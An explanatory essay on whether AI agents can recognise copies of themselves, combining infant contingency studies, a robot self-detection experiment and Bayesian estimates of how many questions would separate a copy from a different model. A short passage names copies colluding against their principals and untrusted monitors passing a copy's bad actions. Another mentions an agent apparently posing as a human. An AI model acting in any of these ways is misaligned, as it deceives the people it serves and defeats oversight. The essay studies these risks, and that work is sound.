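# Can AI agents detect when they are interacting with copies of themselves?

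## What would it mean for an AI agent to recognise a copy of itself?

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and they increasingly deal with other AI agents. Most of them run on a handful of models, so two interacting agents can be the same model with different instructions. The question of whether an agent can notice this resembles an older one about infants, who have to learn which of the movements they see are their own.

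Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent is told to buy 10,000 steel brackets for no more than $2.40 each, and a wholesaler's agent is told to sell them for no less than $2.10. The agents exchange messages about price and delivery until they agree. Both companies rent the same model from the same provider, so each agent is bargaining with a copy of itself, but nobody has told either agent this.

AI agents already negotiate with each other. Keelvar, which sells sourcing software, reports in *The Two-sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* that the first machine-to-machine negotiations on its platform took place in December 2025, and that supplier agents were taking part in over 1,400 purchasing events a month by July 2026. These are the vendor's own figures. Some large firms keep people more involved. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement, according to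 MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. Agents that negotiate with each other are likely to share a model, because there are few models to choose from. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which covers 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, found that the majority rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that most of these agents do not disclose to third parties by default that they are AI.

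Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run something close to the bracket case with real goods. In its *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had a Claude agent that bought and sold belongings for them in an office marketplace, with no human intervention once trading began. Of the four versions of the market run in parallel, the one that counted used Claude Opus 4.5 for every agent, each with a prompt written for its owner. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, all between copies of the same model.

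### What an agent consists of

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one, about 3.5 English characters for Claude according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine these probabilities. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model.

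To write a reply, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The sampling temperature, T, controls how random the pick is. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, the probability of picking it is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), so a low temperature concentrates the choice on the highest-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still give varying answers at this setting, even though it should make replies repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces some of the variation to hardware and to how many requests a machine processes together. Tiny rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning. So if an agent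 asks its counterpart a question and gets an answer unlike its own, it can't conclude that the counterpart is a different model.

The prompt is the text the model receives before it replies, including any standing instructions from the company that deploys it. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once, which is up to a million tokens for the flagship Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Parametric Memory and Context*. In a conversation, the model can draw only on its weights and the text in this window.

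An agent is a model plus software that lets it use tools, read the results and carry on. An instance is one running session, with its own prompt and conversation history. A provider can run thousands of instances of one model at once, and the two bracket negotiators are two such instances.

### Grades of sameness

A copy is an instance with the same weights as the agent, whatever its prompt, history or tools. The manufacturer's and the wholesaler's agents are therefore copies of each other, but they have different policies. A policy is the rule that sets how likely an agent is to take each action given each input. A language model's weights, prompt and sampling settings together determine its policy.

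| What the counterpart is | In the bracket case | A copy? | Same policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, same prompt | A second instance of the manufacturer's own agent | Yes | Yes, if the sampling settings match |
| Same weights, different prompt | The wholesaler's agent | Yes | No |
| A fine-tuned or newer version | The same model after further training on the wholesaler's old negotiations | No | No, though it may be close |
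| Another model in the same family | A smaller, cheaper model from the same provider | No | No |
| An unrelated model that behaves alike | Another developer's model that happens to make similar offers | No | Only if its probabilities match for every input |

Two copies of an agent can act differently even though they share a policy. Instances with identical prompts can sample different tokens, and once each has received the other's first message, they are responding to different histories.

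How differently two copies behave under different prompts depends on what the prompts change. Liang and Xu (2026) studied supply-chain bargaining in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* and found that the patience written into an agent's prompt was the strongest single influence on who got the surplus, accounting for 90% of the explained variance. In Anthropic's marketplace, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether an agent's goods sold or, after adjustment for the owners' higher asking prices, on their sale prices. This may be because patience changes what an agent should accept and when, while several of the marketplace instructions were closer to instructions about tone. A prompt can also change an agent's character as well as its tactics. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, gives the example of one set of weights that supports both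 the polite assistant Claude and a sneaky character called Fraud.

Fine-tuning, or further training on additional data, changes a model's weights, so a fine-tuned version is no longer a copy in the strict sense. Models in the same family can differ even more. Two of the four office markets mixed Opus 4.5 with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model at the time. For the same item, Opus received $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Both models are called Claude, so an agent that learns its counterpart "is Claude" knows the model family but not which weights the counterpart has.

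An unrelated model can give the same answers as the agent more often than chance. This tendency, called response correlation, may be strong on one kind of question and absent on another, so agreement about the price of brackets, for example, is poor evidence that the two share a policy.

### Which of these is "itself"?

None of these grades clearly settles whether the counterpart is the same agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that copies of one set of weights may well be separate agents. The entity with coherent goals might include memory and context as well as weights. Its goals might also be indexical, meaning they refer to whoever holds them, in which case a copy's success would not matter to the original. The bracket negotiators have goals of this kind, since each has instructions to get a good price for its own company.

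Models do not have a settled answer either. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five models whether another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences was them. Fewer than 1% of responses said it was. They then trained versions of each model on plain statements about what "I" refers to. Versions that learned to identify with their weights accepted the other deployment as themselves in 70% of responses, and versions that learned to identify with their preferences did so in 83%. Versions that learned to identify with a single running process never did. For a model that identifies with its preferences, even an unrelated system with the same preferences would count as "me".

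Asking a model "is that you?" is therefore a bad test of detection. The models in that experiment already had the facts about the other deployment, and most still answered no, so a denial can reflect a view about identity rather than a failure to notice the resemblance.

Research on the subject mostly avoids the difficulty by defining "self" functionally. Self-recognition then means that a model can tell its own output, or a copy's, from the output of others, which implies nothing about whether it is conscious. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses "self" in this way, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself.

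### Why a copy looks like any other counterpart

Copies of a model cannot normally learn about each other's conversations through their shared weights, because conversations do not normally change the weights. Even within one conversation, what looks like memory is mostly text that the application sends again. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide, describes the service as stateless by default, so the application sends the full conversation history with every request. The manufacturer's agent therefore cannot see the wholesaler's prompt or the reasoning behind its offers unless someone puts them into its own context window, for instance through a shared memory file.

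The format of the conversation does little to help an agent recognise a copy either. Chat systems label text by role, typically "system" for standing instructions, "user" for incoming messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. OpenAI (2024), in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, notes that the application always sets the role and that "user" is also a catch-all for data. When the wholesaler's agent writes an offer, its own record labels the text "assistant". The manufacturer's software then passes the same words to its agent as a user message or as the result of a tool call, so that agent can't tell from the label whether a copy or a human sales clerk wrote them. Even the "assistant" label doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, since developers can write earlier assistant turns themselves.

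Protocols that connect agents follow a similar pattern. In the agent-to-agent protocol A2A, messages from the side that makes the request have the role "user" and messages from the side that responds have the role "agent", according to A2A Project's *Key Concepts*. Agents introduce themselves with a card. The version in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* has fields for a name, a description, interfaces, a version and skills, but none for the underlying model, although a developer could mention the model in the description.

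Keeping roles separate from identity protects the manufacturer if the wholesaler's agent turns out to be hostile. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, assigns trust by a party's role in the conversation, not by what kind of entity it is, so a copy gets no authority from being a copy. Its examples include a negotiation against another agent that may or may not be an instance of Claude. When one Claude instance directs others as subagents, it should treat what they send back as information, not as orders.

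### Being told, inferring, acting and behaving alike

Suppose the two agents settle quickly at $2.25, halfway between their limits. Even an observer who knows that they share a model would need separate evidence for each of four claims to conclude that they recognised each other.

An agent may know that it is dealing with a copy because it was told, and reading its context window will show whether it was. In the office marketplace, an agent acting for an employee named Mikaela offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and explained that they were a gift to itself, Claude. The seller's agent replied that it was delighted the balls were going to "a fellow Claude". The buyer had just supplied that fact, so the reply does not show that the seller's agent recognised a copy. Both agents were Opus because the whole market was, but in a mixed market Opus and Haiku could have had the same exchange, since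 both are Claude models. What an agent says about itself can also mislead. Another agent in the experiment chatted about moving into a new place, which Anthropic suspects was Claude playing the part of a human online.

A stronger claim is that the agent infers what it faces from the counterpart's answers, timing or style, or from contingency, the degree to which an event depends on and follows one's own action. Showing this requires trials in which the prompt doesn't reveal the answer and the counterpart is sometimes a different model, so that always guessing "copy" doesn't count as success. In a test of this kind, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025, *Know Thyself?*) asked ten models to identify their own writing. Accuracy was rarely above chance, and only four models ever named themselves as the author of any text.

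An agent may believe it is facing a copy of itself without acting on that belief, and the belief need not be true. Testing whether the belief affects behaviour requires a comparison in which only the belief changes. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play a game in which each player repeatedly decides how many of 10 points to put into a shared pot. When both players were told to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o put in about 2.25 points less on average if the prompt named its opponent as GPT-4o than if the prompt called it "another AI agent". The opponent was actually Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the belief, because the prompt supplied a name and left the model to connect that name with itself. In one reasoning trace, Claude Sonnet 4 had been told it was playing "Claude Sonnet 4" and concluded only that it faced another AI.

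Finally, copies can behave alike without recognising each other. In a later experiment, Long and Teplica had each model play against three real copies of itself, all with the same instructions, and in half the games the prompt did not identify the other players. If four such players contribute similar amounts, their shared policy is enough to explain this. The bracket agents have different prompts, but the same training may have led both to treat an even split as fair. To test for this, a researcher can give the same choice to separate instances that have no information about each other and count how often they agree.

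Whether agents recognise their copies or only share habits with them determines which remedies could work. If two agents collude against the interests of the companies they work for because each knows it faces a copy, hiding their identities may stop them. It won't help if they collude out of a habit that both acquired in training. The same distinction applies to untrusted monitoring, in which a model that may itself be misaligned, often a copy of the agent, reviews the agent's actions. The monitor might pass a bad action because it recognised that a copy produced it, or because it has the same blind spot as the agent.

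## How do infants tell their own movements from someone else's?

Most research on inferring "that is me" from contingency concerns babies. A baby in a cot sees feet, faces, curtains and toys move, and has to work out which of them belong to its own body. One way is to compare what it sees with what it feels. When the baby kicks, it sees the movement and also feels it through proprioception, the sense of how one's own body is moving. The sight of the kick matches the feeling in rhythm, direction and force more closely than anything else in the room does.

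### Legs on two screens

*Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception* (Bahrick and Watson, 1985) tested whether five-month-olds notice the match between the movements they feel and the movements they see. Each baby sat for four minutes in front of two television screens. One screen showed live video of the baby's own legs and feet, and the other showed legs that moved independently of the baby.

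Earlier studies had shown babies their faces, so the babies could have used eye contact to tell a live image from a recording, because only a live image of their own face looks back whenever they look at it. Showing them their legs instead removed that cue. All the babies wore the same bright yellow booties, and the recording of "another baby" showed the infant tested just before, filmed while watching the same kind of display. Across the group, the live and recorded films therefore contained about the same amount of kicking.

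Twenty babies took part in each of three experiments.

| Experiment | What the second screen showed | Could babies see their own legs directly? | Looking time spent on the second screen | Babies who looked at it longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another baby's legs | Yes | 65% | 16 of 20 |
| 2 | Another baby's legs | No | 66% | 17 of 20 |
| 3 | The same baby's legs, recorded a few minutes earlier | No | 69% | 18 of 20 |

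In all three experiments, the share differed significantly from the 50% expected if the babies could not tell the screens apart. In the first, a baby could have looked down at its legs and compared them with the screens. In the second, the researchers hid the baby's legs under a large bib stretched from its neck to a tray. The babies did just as well, so they must have been comparing the picture with what they felt, unless they recognised their own legs or clothes. The third experiment dealt with that possibility by showing the same legs in the same clothes on both screens.

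The babies in the third experiment reacted to a recording of themselves much as the others had reacted to a stranger. They were responding to the link between the picture and their current movements, and it made little difference whose legs the picture showed.

The results don't explain why babies preferred the unconnected legs. Bahrick and Watson suggest that the live picture bored the babies because it repeated what they could already feel. They also leave open whether the babies took the live legs to be their own or only noticed that what they saw matched what they felt.

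### Two probabilities and a time window

John Watson, the second author, later turned the idea into a procedure. His chapter *Detection of self* (1994) deals only with the moment-to-moment ability to separate self from non-self, and sets aside the concept of oneself that a child develops later. Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, describes the two quantities that Watson's procedure uses:

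- The sufficiency index looks forward from the action. Of all the baby's kicks, what share had a movement follow within a set time?
- The necessity index looks backward from the event. Of all the movements the baby saw, what share had a kick come before them within that time?

The names are easy to mix up (Stoytchev's own formulas swap them), so it is safer to go by what each index counts.

Suppose a baby kicks at 2, 7, 11, 16 and 20 seconds, and a movement counts as connected if it starts within one second after a kick. These invented figures show what the baby would find for five things it might be watching:

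| What the baby watches | When movements start (seconds) | Kicks followed by a movement | Movements preceded by a kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live video of its own legs | 2.1, 7.1, 11.1, 16.1, 20.1 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| A mother who often responds | 2.8, 7.9, 13.5, 16.7, 20.6, 23.4 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| A recording of another baby | 4.6, 7.4, 9.2, 13.8, 18.5, 22.3 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
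| A mobile swinging in a draught | Every second from 0.5 to 24.5 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/25 = 0.20 |
| A mobile tied loosely to one foot | 7.3 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/1 = 1.00 |

The two mobiles show why one probability isn't enough. The first moves all the time, so it moves after every kick. The second moves only after a kick, but most kicks don't move it. Both probabilities are 1.00 only for the live video.

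The choice of window matters just as much. If the baby allowed three seconds instead of one, every kick would have a movement after it in the other baby's recording, and every movement would have a kick before it, so the recording would get a perfect score and the mother would not. With a half-second window, the mother's score would fall to zero, because her quickest response takes 0.6 seconds. A baby therefore has to learn how long its own movements take to show up before it can use either probability.

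According to Stoytchev, Watson interpreted a score of perfect contingency as a sign of the baby's own body and imperfect contingency as a sign of something outside it. An absence of contingency is ambiguous, because a baby's own foot can also move without a kick, for example when a parent lifts it.

An infant could also detect its effect on a mobile moving in a draught by estimating how much its kick changes what happens. In *From Kicking to Causality*, Xu and Triesch (2025) simulated an infant lying under a mobile, with one limb tied to it by an invisible rope. They rewarded the infant for the difference between what it saw after an action and what it saw on average. With this reward, it learned which limb moved the mobile, even when a random outside force kept shaking it. Simpler rewards, such as one for the amount of visible change, worked when the mobile was otherwise still but failed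 completely when the outside force was added.

### A change of preference at three months?

If perfect contingency marks the self, high but imperfect contingency might mark other people. A mother responds to many of her baby's smiles, but not to all of them and not instantly. *Infomax Control as a Model of Real Time Behavior* (Movellan, 2005) describes the earlier experiment that led Watson to this idea. Two-month-olds lay on a pressure-sensitive pillow that moved a mobile when they turned their heads. After four daily ten-minute sessions, they moved their heads more than babies whose mobile moved independently of them, and they had started to smile and coo at the mobile. Watson concluded that babies identify caregivers partly by how the caregivers respond to them, and that this matters more than what a face looks like.

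Gergely and Watson (1999), in *Early social-emotional development*, developed this into a theory of how babies' interests change. According to the summary in *The obscure object of desire* (2001), infants are born with a mechanism that seeks out perfect contingency, which helps them discover their own bodies. At around three months, the mechanism starts to prefer less-than-perfect contingency, which shifts their interest towards people.

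Some of the evidence for the switch comes from a fourth experiment by Bahrick and Watson, which repeated the bib experiment with 29 three-month-olds. On average, the babies spent 47% of their looking time on the other baby's legs, no different from chance. But only three babies spent between 40% and 60% of the time on the other baby, while 14 spent less and 12 spent more. Some of the babies may have already switched while others hadn't, but Bahrick and Watson acknowledge that babies who just stared at the left or right screen would produce the same pattern.

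A larger gap in this evidence is that the second screen showed legs whose movements had no connection to the baby's, while the theory is about "high but imperfect" contingency. A five-month-old who prefers that display has lost interest in perfect contingency, but may not have gained any interest in imperfect contingency.

*Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution* (Tauzin and Gergely, 2021) is a better test of the middle region, where responses are only partly predictable. Ten-month-old babies watched two unfamiliar objects take turns making short sequences of sounds. The reply was always identical to the first sequence, partly matched it, or was random. One object then turned towards one of two toys. The babies looked longer at that toy only if the earlier replies had partly matched, which suggests that they took the object to be an agent directing its attention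 at something. This supports the idea that partial predictability marks a social partner. However, the babies were watching an exchange between others, not the effects of their own actions, and a single age group can't show when a preference changes.

*The obscure object of desire* also proposes that in autism a genetic defect prevents the switch. It reports preliminary support from an experiment that compared how children with and without autism reacted to perfect contingency and to imitation. Because the experiment compared groups of children, it can't show a baby's preference changing either.

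Other results fit the theory less well. In *Contingency, imitation, and affect sharing*, Markova and Legerstee observed babies with their mothers at 5 and 13 weeks. At 5 weeks, well before the supposed switch, babies of highly attuned mothers already gazed and smiled more during natural play than when their mothers imitated them. Babies of less attuned mothers showed no difference at 5 weeks, and at 13 weeks they gazed more during imitation. The quality of the relationship seems to matter at least as much as age.

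Maister, Hodossy and colleagues (2020), in *Self or (M)other?*, stroked the cheeks of 21 babies aged six to eight months while the babies watched two videos of a face being stroked. One video was in time with the strokes on the baby's own cheek, and the other was three seconds out of step. The babies preferred the synchronised video if the face was their mother's, but not if it was a stranger's. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, seven- and ten-month-olds also preferred to watch a doll's legs being stroked in time with their own. So babies are still interested in perfect matches long after three months, at least for touch. But these babies weren't causing the strokes, and Watson's theory is mainly about the effects of a baby's own actions.

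The remaining objection depends on where imitation falls on the contingency scale. *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* found, in a small and mostly male sample, that babies preferred being imitated, which is highly contingent, to lower levels of contingency. This looks like a preference for near-perfect contingency at an age when it should have faded. But *The obscure object of desire* classes imitation as high but imperfect contingency, which would make the result support the theory. Without an agreed line between "perfect" and "nearly perfect", almost any preference for imitation can be used as evidence for or against the theory.

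There is good evidence that babies distinguish degrees of contingency and treat partly predictable partners as social, but much weaker evidence for a built-in switch at three months.

### From detecting movement to recognising oneself

A natural extension of the theory is that detecting contingency is the first step towards recognising oneself in a mirror, which children begin to do in their second year. *No evidence for infants' contingency detection as a precursor of toddlers' self-recognition* (Klein-Radukic and Zmyj, 2020) tested this by following 113 children. When the babies were six and nine months old, the researchers measured whether each one looked longer at a live view of itself or an unconnected one. At 18 months the children were tested on whether they recognised their own faces and legs in a mirror, and at 26 months they did further self-recognition tasks, including one with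 their faces on video. Neither a baby's ability to tell the two views apart nor its preference between them predicted how well it did on the later tasks.

This counts against the idea that self-recognition develops directly from contingency detection, but children could still need contingency detection first. If nearly all six-month-olds can detect contingency, differences in their looking times may mostly reflect boredom or mood, and would predict little even if the skill were essential. Klein-Radukic and Zmyj, however, interpret the result as support for the view that self-recognition emerges independently of experience with contingency.

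The finding does not contradict Watson's narrower claim about moment-to-moment detection. It also fits a distinction in *Development of visual self recognition in infancy* (Bahrick, Moss and Fadil, 1996) between two early sources of information about the self: how one looks, and how one's movements feel and appear. A toddler who recognises a photograph of itself must be relying on how it looks, since a photograph doesn't move. An AI agent might likewise recognise its own writing style without being able to tell which events it caused, or the reverse, so a test of one ability is a poor guide to the other.

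### A robot that finds its own body

Stoytchev turned Watson's two probabilities into a program for a robot arm with six coloured markers on it. A camera watched the markers while the arm made 500 random movements over about 45 minutes. The program worked in two stages.

The program first learned the time window by recording, each time a marker started to move, how long ago the last motor command had gone out. Most delays clustered around 1.03 seconds. Stoytchev allowed 25% on either side, which gave a window of about 0.78 to 1.29 seconds. He made the margin proportional to the delay because animals' errors in judging time grow in proportion to the interval.

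Next, the program calculated both probabilities for each marker and classed it as "self" if both exceeded 0.75. This needed a correction that Watson had not foreseen, because a marker on the shoulder stays still when only the wrist moves and so did not move after many of the commands. Stoytchev therefore counted each combination of joints separately and required a marker to respond reliably to at least one combination.

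The program could then pick out its own arm when a second arm was in view. The robot's own markers scored at least 0.90 on both measures, and the other arm's scored no more than 0.23. Stoytchev had only one robot, so the second arm was footage of the same arm from another session, pasted into the picture. It had the same body and ran the same program but made different random choices, which is close to the situation of two instances of one language model. The program classed this double as "other". Contingency alone can't distinguish a copy from a stranger, because a copy, unlike a reflection, moves independently of the agent.

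Stoytchev also had the second arm imitate the first after 0.66 seconds. When the robot had already learned its own delay, this was the easiest case, because the imitator's movements nearly always fell outside the window. When the robot had to learn its delay while the other arm was imitating it, its estimate was 1.36 seconds, between the true delays of the two arms. In a last test, a television showed the arm live from a second camera, and the program classed five of the six markers on the screen as "self". It missed the sixth because the marker's colour blended into the wall behind it.

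### Acting in order to find out

Stoytchev's robot moved at random and analysed the results, but an agent can learn faster by choosing when to act. In 1986 Movellan and Watson placed ten-month-olds in front of a robot head, a box with geometric patterns on its sides that could beep, flash and turn. The box responded to what some babies did, while for others it replayed the same lights and sounds regardless of their behaviour. Babies with the responsive box made five times as many sounds, and they followed its turns as if it were looking at something.

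One boy, Baby-9, made seven sounds in the first 43 seconds, and the box responded to each one. Most people who watch the video agree that by the third or fourth sound he had worked out that the box was responding to him. He also paused after each sound, as if waiting for a reply.

Movellan's model treats this as a choice between two hypotheses. If nobody is responding, noises are as likely just after the baby's own sound as at any other time. If somebody is, the rate in that period is different. Neither rate is known in advance, so the model averages over all possible rates. For a period with *a* noisy moments and *b* silent ones, this gives

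F(a, b) = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

With *a* and *b* counted just after the baby's sounds, and *c* and *d* counted in the background, the evidence for a responsive partner is

F(a, b) × F(c, d) / F(a + c, b + d).

Suppose each sound gets a reply and five silent moments pass between sounds. After one sound the ratio is (1/2 × 1/6) / (1/42) = 3.5, after two it is 26, and after three it is about 242. A baby who started with a 1% belief that someone was responding would be at 3% after the first sound, 21% after the second and 71% after the third. If the baby never made a sound, or never stopped, it would have nothing to compare and the ratio would stay at 1.

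The model then times its sounds to minimize uncertainty in the long run. While the baby is hearing itself, it learns nothing about anyone else, so an agent that planned only one step ahead would never make a sound. The best policy was close to making a sound when another look at the reply period would reduce uncertainty roughly nine times as much as another look at the background. Nobody programmed the model to take turns, but it fell silent after each sound because it could learn most then.

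In a simulation with realistic human reply times, the model made six sounds in 43 seconds, on average 5.92 seconds apart, compared with 5.83 seconds for Baby-9. The match is close, but it is based on one child, and Movellan reports that most of the babies in the experiment did not behave optimally and seemed apprehensive at first.

Movellan also ran the model on a small humanoid robot with a loudspeaker and a microphone, and showed it at talks and two conferences. In ordinary offices, the robot decided within a few sounds whether anyone was responding to it, and detected within seconds when a person turned away to talk to someone else. At the noisier conference, people had to stand close and speak loudly for it to work. Movellan gives no error rates for these demonstrations.

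## What evidence would distinguish a copy from a different model?

Contingency does little to help an agent that only exchanges messages identify a copy of itself. Every offer the manufacturer's agent sends gets a reply, and no reply arrives unless it has sent something. Both of Watson's probabilities are therefore 1.00, whether the wholesaler uses a copy of the agent, another company's model or a punctual sales clerk. The agent can conclude, as Baby-9 did, that somebody is responding to it, but it can't tell who that is.

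The infant analogy no longer applies here, because a reflection repeats the agent's own action, while a copy gives the answer the agent would give to the same input. If the manufacturer's agent opens at $2.15, a program that echoed messages would send back $2.15. A copy working for the wholesaler might ask for $2.38, because its prompt tells it to sell, and its reply would look nothing like the agent's message. The likeness appears only when both answer the same question separately, and it appears even if neither affects the other.

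*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's choice therefore becomes evidence about what similar agents will choose, even though it doesn't cause their choices. The paper gives two reasons why agents might be similar: a shared origin, such as the same base model, or separate development towards the same solution. A matching answer could come from either, so an agent has to know how often unrelated models match before it can treat a match as a sign of a copy.

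### How much a matching answer proves

Suppose the manufacturer's agent asks its counterpart to name a metal. It should settle on its own answer first, because once the counterpart's answer is in its context window, that answer may influence its own. Say the agent's policy gives "steel" 75% of the time, "copper" 15% and "iron" 10%. A counterpart with the same policy matches it with probability

0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595, or about 60%.

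If a policy gives answer i with probability pᵢ, two instances that share it agree with probability Σpᵢ². If the counterpart has a different policy with probabilities qᵢ, they agree with probability Σpᵢqᵢ. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) calls the first quantity the self-agreement rate and the second the agreement rate. A different model that says "steel" 45% of the time, "copper" 20% and "iron" 35% would match the agent about 40% of the time.

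The agent can then use Bayes' rule to update its belief, multiplying the prior odds that its counterpart is a copy by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If 10% of the counterparts it might meet share its policy, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A match is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 times as likely from a copy as from the other model, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. A mismatch multiplies them by 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67.

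To be 95% sure, the agent needs odds of 19 to 1, which means multiplying the prior odds by 171. It is easier to add up evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds, and 171 is about 7.4 bits. If copies agree at rate a and different models at rate b, then a question put to a real copy yields on average

a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) bits.

If the rates are 60% and 40%, each question yields 0.12 bits, so the agent needs about 63 questions. If they are 90% and 40%, each question yields 0.79 bits, and nine or ten are enough. With a prior of even odds, the agent needs only 4.2 bits, or about 36 questions at the 60% and 40% rates.

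The 63 questions are an average. The agent needs 13 more matches than mismatches, and after 63 questions about half of real copies would still be below that margin.

Counting matches also wastes information. In the example, a copy is 1.67 times as likely as the other model to answer "steel" but less than a third as likely to answer "iron". If the agent weighted each answer by these ratios, it would gain 0.31 bits per question and need about 24 questions. But it would have to know both models' probabilities, and an agent can't normally read its own. It could estimate its own by asking many fresh instances of itself the same question, if it had a tool for doing so.

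Raw agreement can even mislead, because a model that always outputs "steel" would match the agent 75% of the time, more often than a copy does.

The calculation assumes the questions are independent. In a real conversation, the counterpart can see its earlier answers, so after saying "steel" once, it may pick something else. Sixty-three questions about metals may also all test the same habit.

It also assumes that the agent knows both rates, and a mistake about them does more damage. Suppose the agent expects different models to match it 40% of the time, but its counterpart is a related model that matches it 55% of the time. Each question then adds about 0.06 bits in favour of a copy. After roughly 127 questions, the agent would be 95% sure that its counterpart is a copy, and further questions would make it more confident in this mistake. It would need about 1,000 questions to tell a copy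 that matches 60% of the time from a related model that matches 55% of the time.

### How often different models agree

Questions with one right answer are poor tests, because any two good models will match on them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and questions that usually had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they had different makers and architectures.

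*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports newer figures for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set of questions, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families. Chen measured whether models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. They suggest that shared mistakes barely distinguish models in the same family from models in different families. An agent would also find mistakes less useful than a researcher with an answer key would, because the agent doesn't know which of its answers are wrong.

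Open-ended questions leave more room for models to differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to 100 of them and found an average similarity of 71% to 82% between different models. The score measures how close the answers are in meaning, not what share of them matched. It is calculated from embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers that a program can compare. Two answers to the same question will share a topic and vocabulary whatever they say, which raises their score.

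Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that among pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) makes a similar correction for a task in which models pick the key sentences of a document. For one pair of models, 62% of the chosen sentences were the same, but sentence position and length alone would have produced 42% overlap.

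Ballestero and colleagues avoided the problem by counting exact matches. They asked 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Each model got each of the 12 questions 50 times, in separate conversations. In some versions, they told the model it would be rewarded for matching another language model's answer, or for giving a different one. The last two columns below come from applying the formula above to their averages.

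| Instruction | Two copies agree | Two different models agree | Bits per question | Questions needed to go from 10% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name any valid answer | 58% | 36% | 0.14 | 52 |
| Name any valid answer, after thinking thoroughly | 45% | 26% | 0.12 | 61 |
| Match the other model | 72% | 52% | 0.12 | 62 |
| Differ from the other model | 27% | 8% | 0.23 | 32 |

Copies agree most often when they are trying to match, but different models also agree more often then, so a match is weaker evidence that two agents are copies. Telling the agents to give different answers is the best test, because different models nearly always do so, while copies tend to give the same "unusual" answer. Part of this test's advantage comes from one model, Gemma 3 27B, which matched its copies 93% of the time even when told to differ.

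The rates behind these averages vary widely between models. When free to name anything, Gemma agreed with its copies 92% of the time, but a small DeepSeek model did so only 28% of the time, less often than two different models agree on average. An agent running on that DeepSeek model would mistake a copy for a different model if it judged by the average rates.

### Which questions separate models?

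A good question is one that the agent answers consistently and that other models answer differently. Few everyday questions are like this. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word examples from 96 categories, eight times each. The models said "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "hammer" equally often when asked for a tool. If an agent would always say "oak", hearing it from the counterpart provides only 0.07 bits of evidence that the counterpart is a copy, and the agent would need about 100 such answers in a row to become 95% sure.

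The same answer is better evidence that the counterpart isn't a person. In a survey of American undergraduates that Parikh uses for comparison, 31% named an oak first, so "oak" provides about 1.7 bits of evidence for a copy over a human clerk.

Unusual answers are stronger evidence of a copy, but different models often give the same unusual answer. Claude Fable 5 answered "mango" all eight times Parikh asked it to name a fruit. Most models answer "apple", and "mango" makes up about 13% of all answers, so a Claude Fable 5 agent that gets the answer "mango" gains about 2.9 bits of evidence that the other agent is a copy. Three independent answers this distinctive would be enough for 95% confidence. But GPT-5.6 Terra, another company's model, also answered "mango" eight times out of eight. Parikh found that models that don't give the most popular answer mostly give the same second choice. For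 example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

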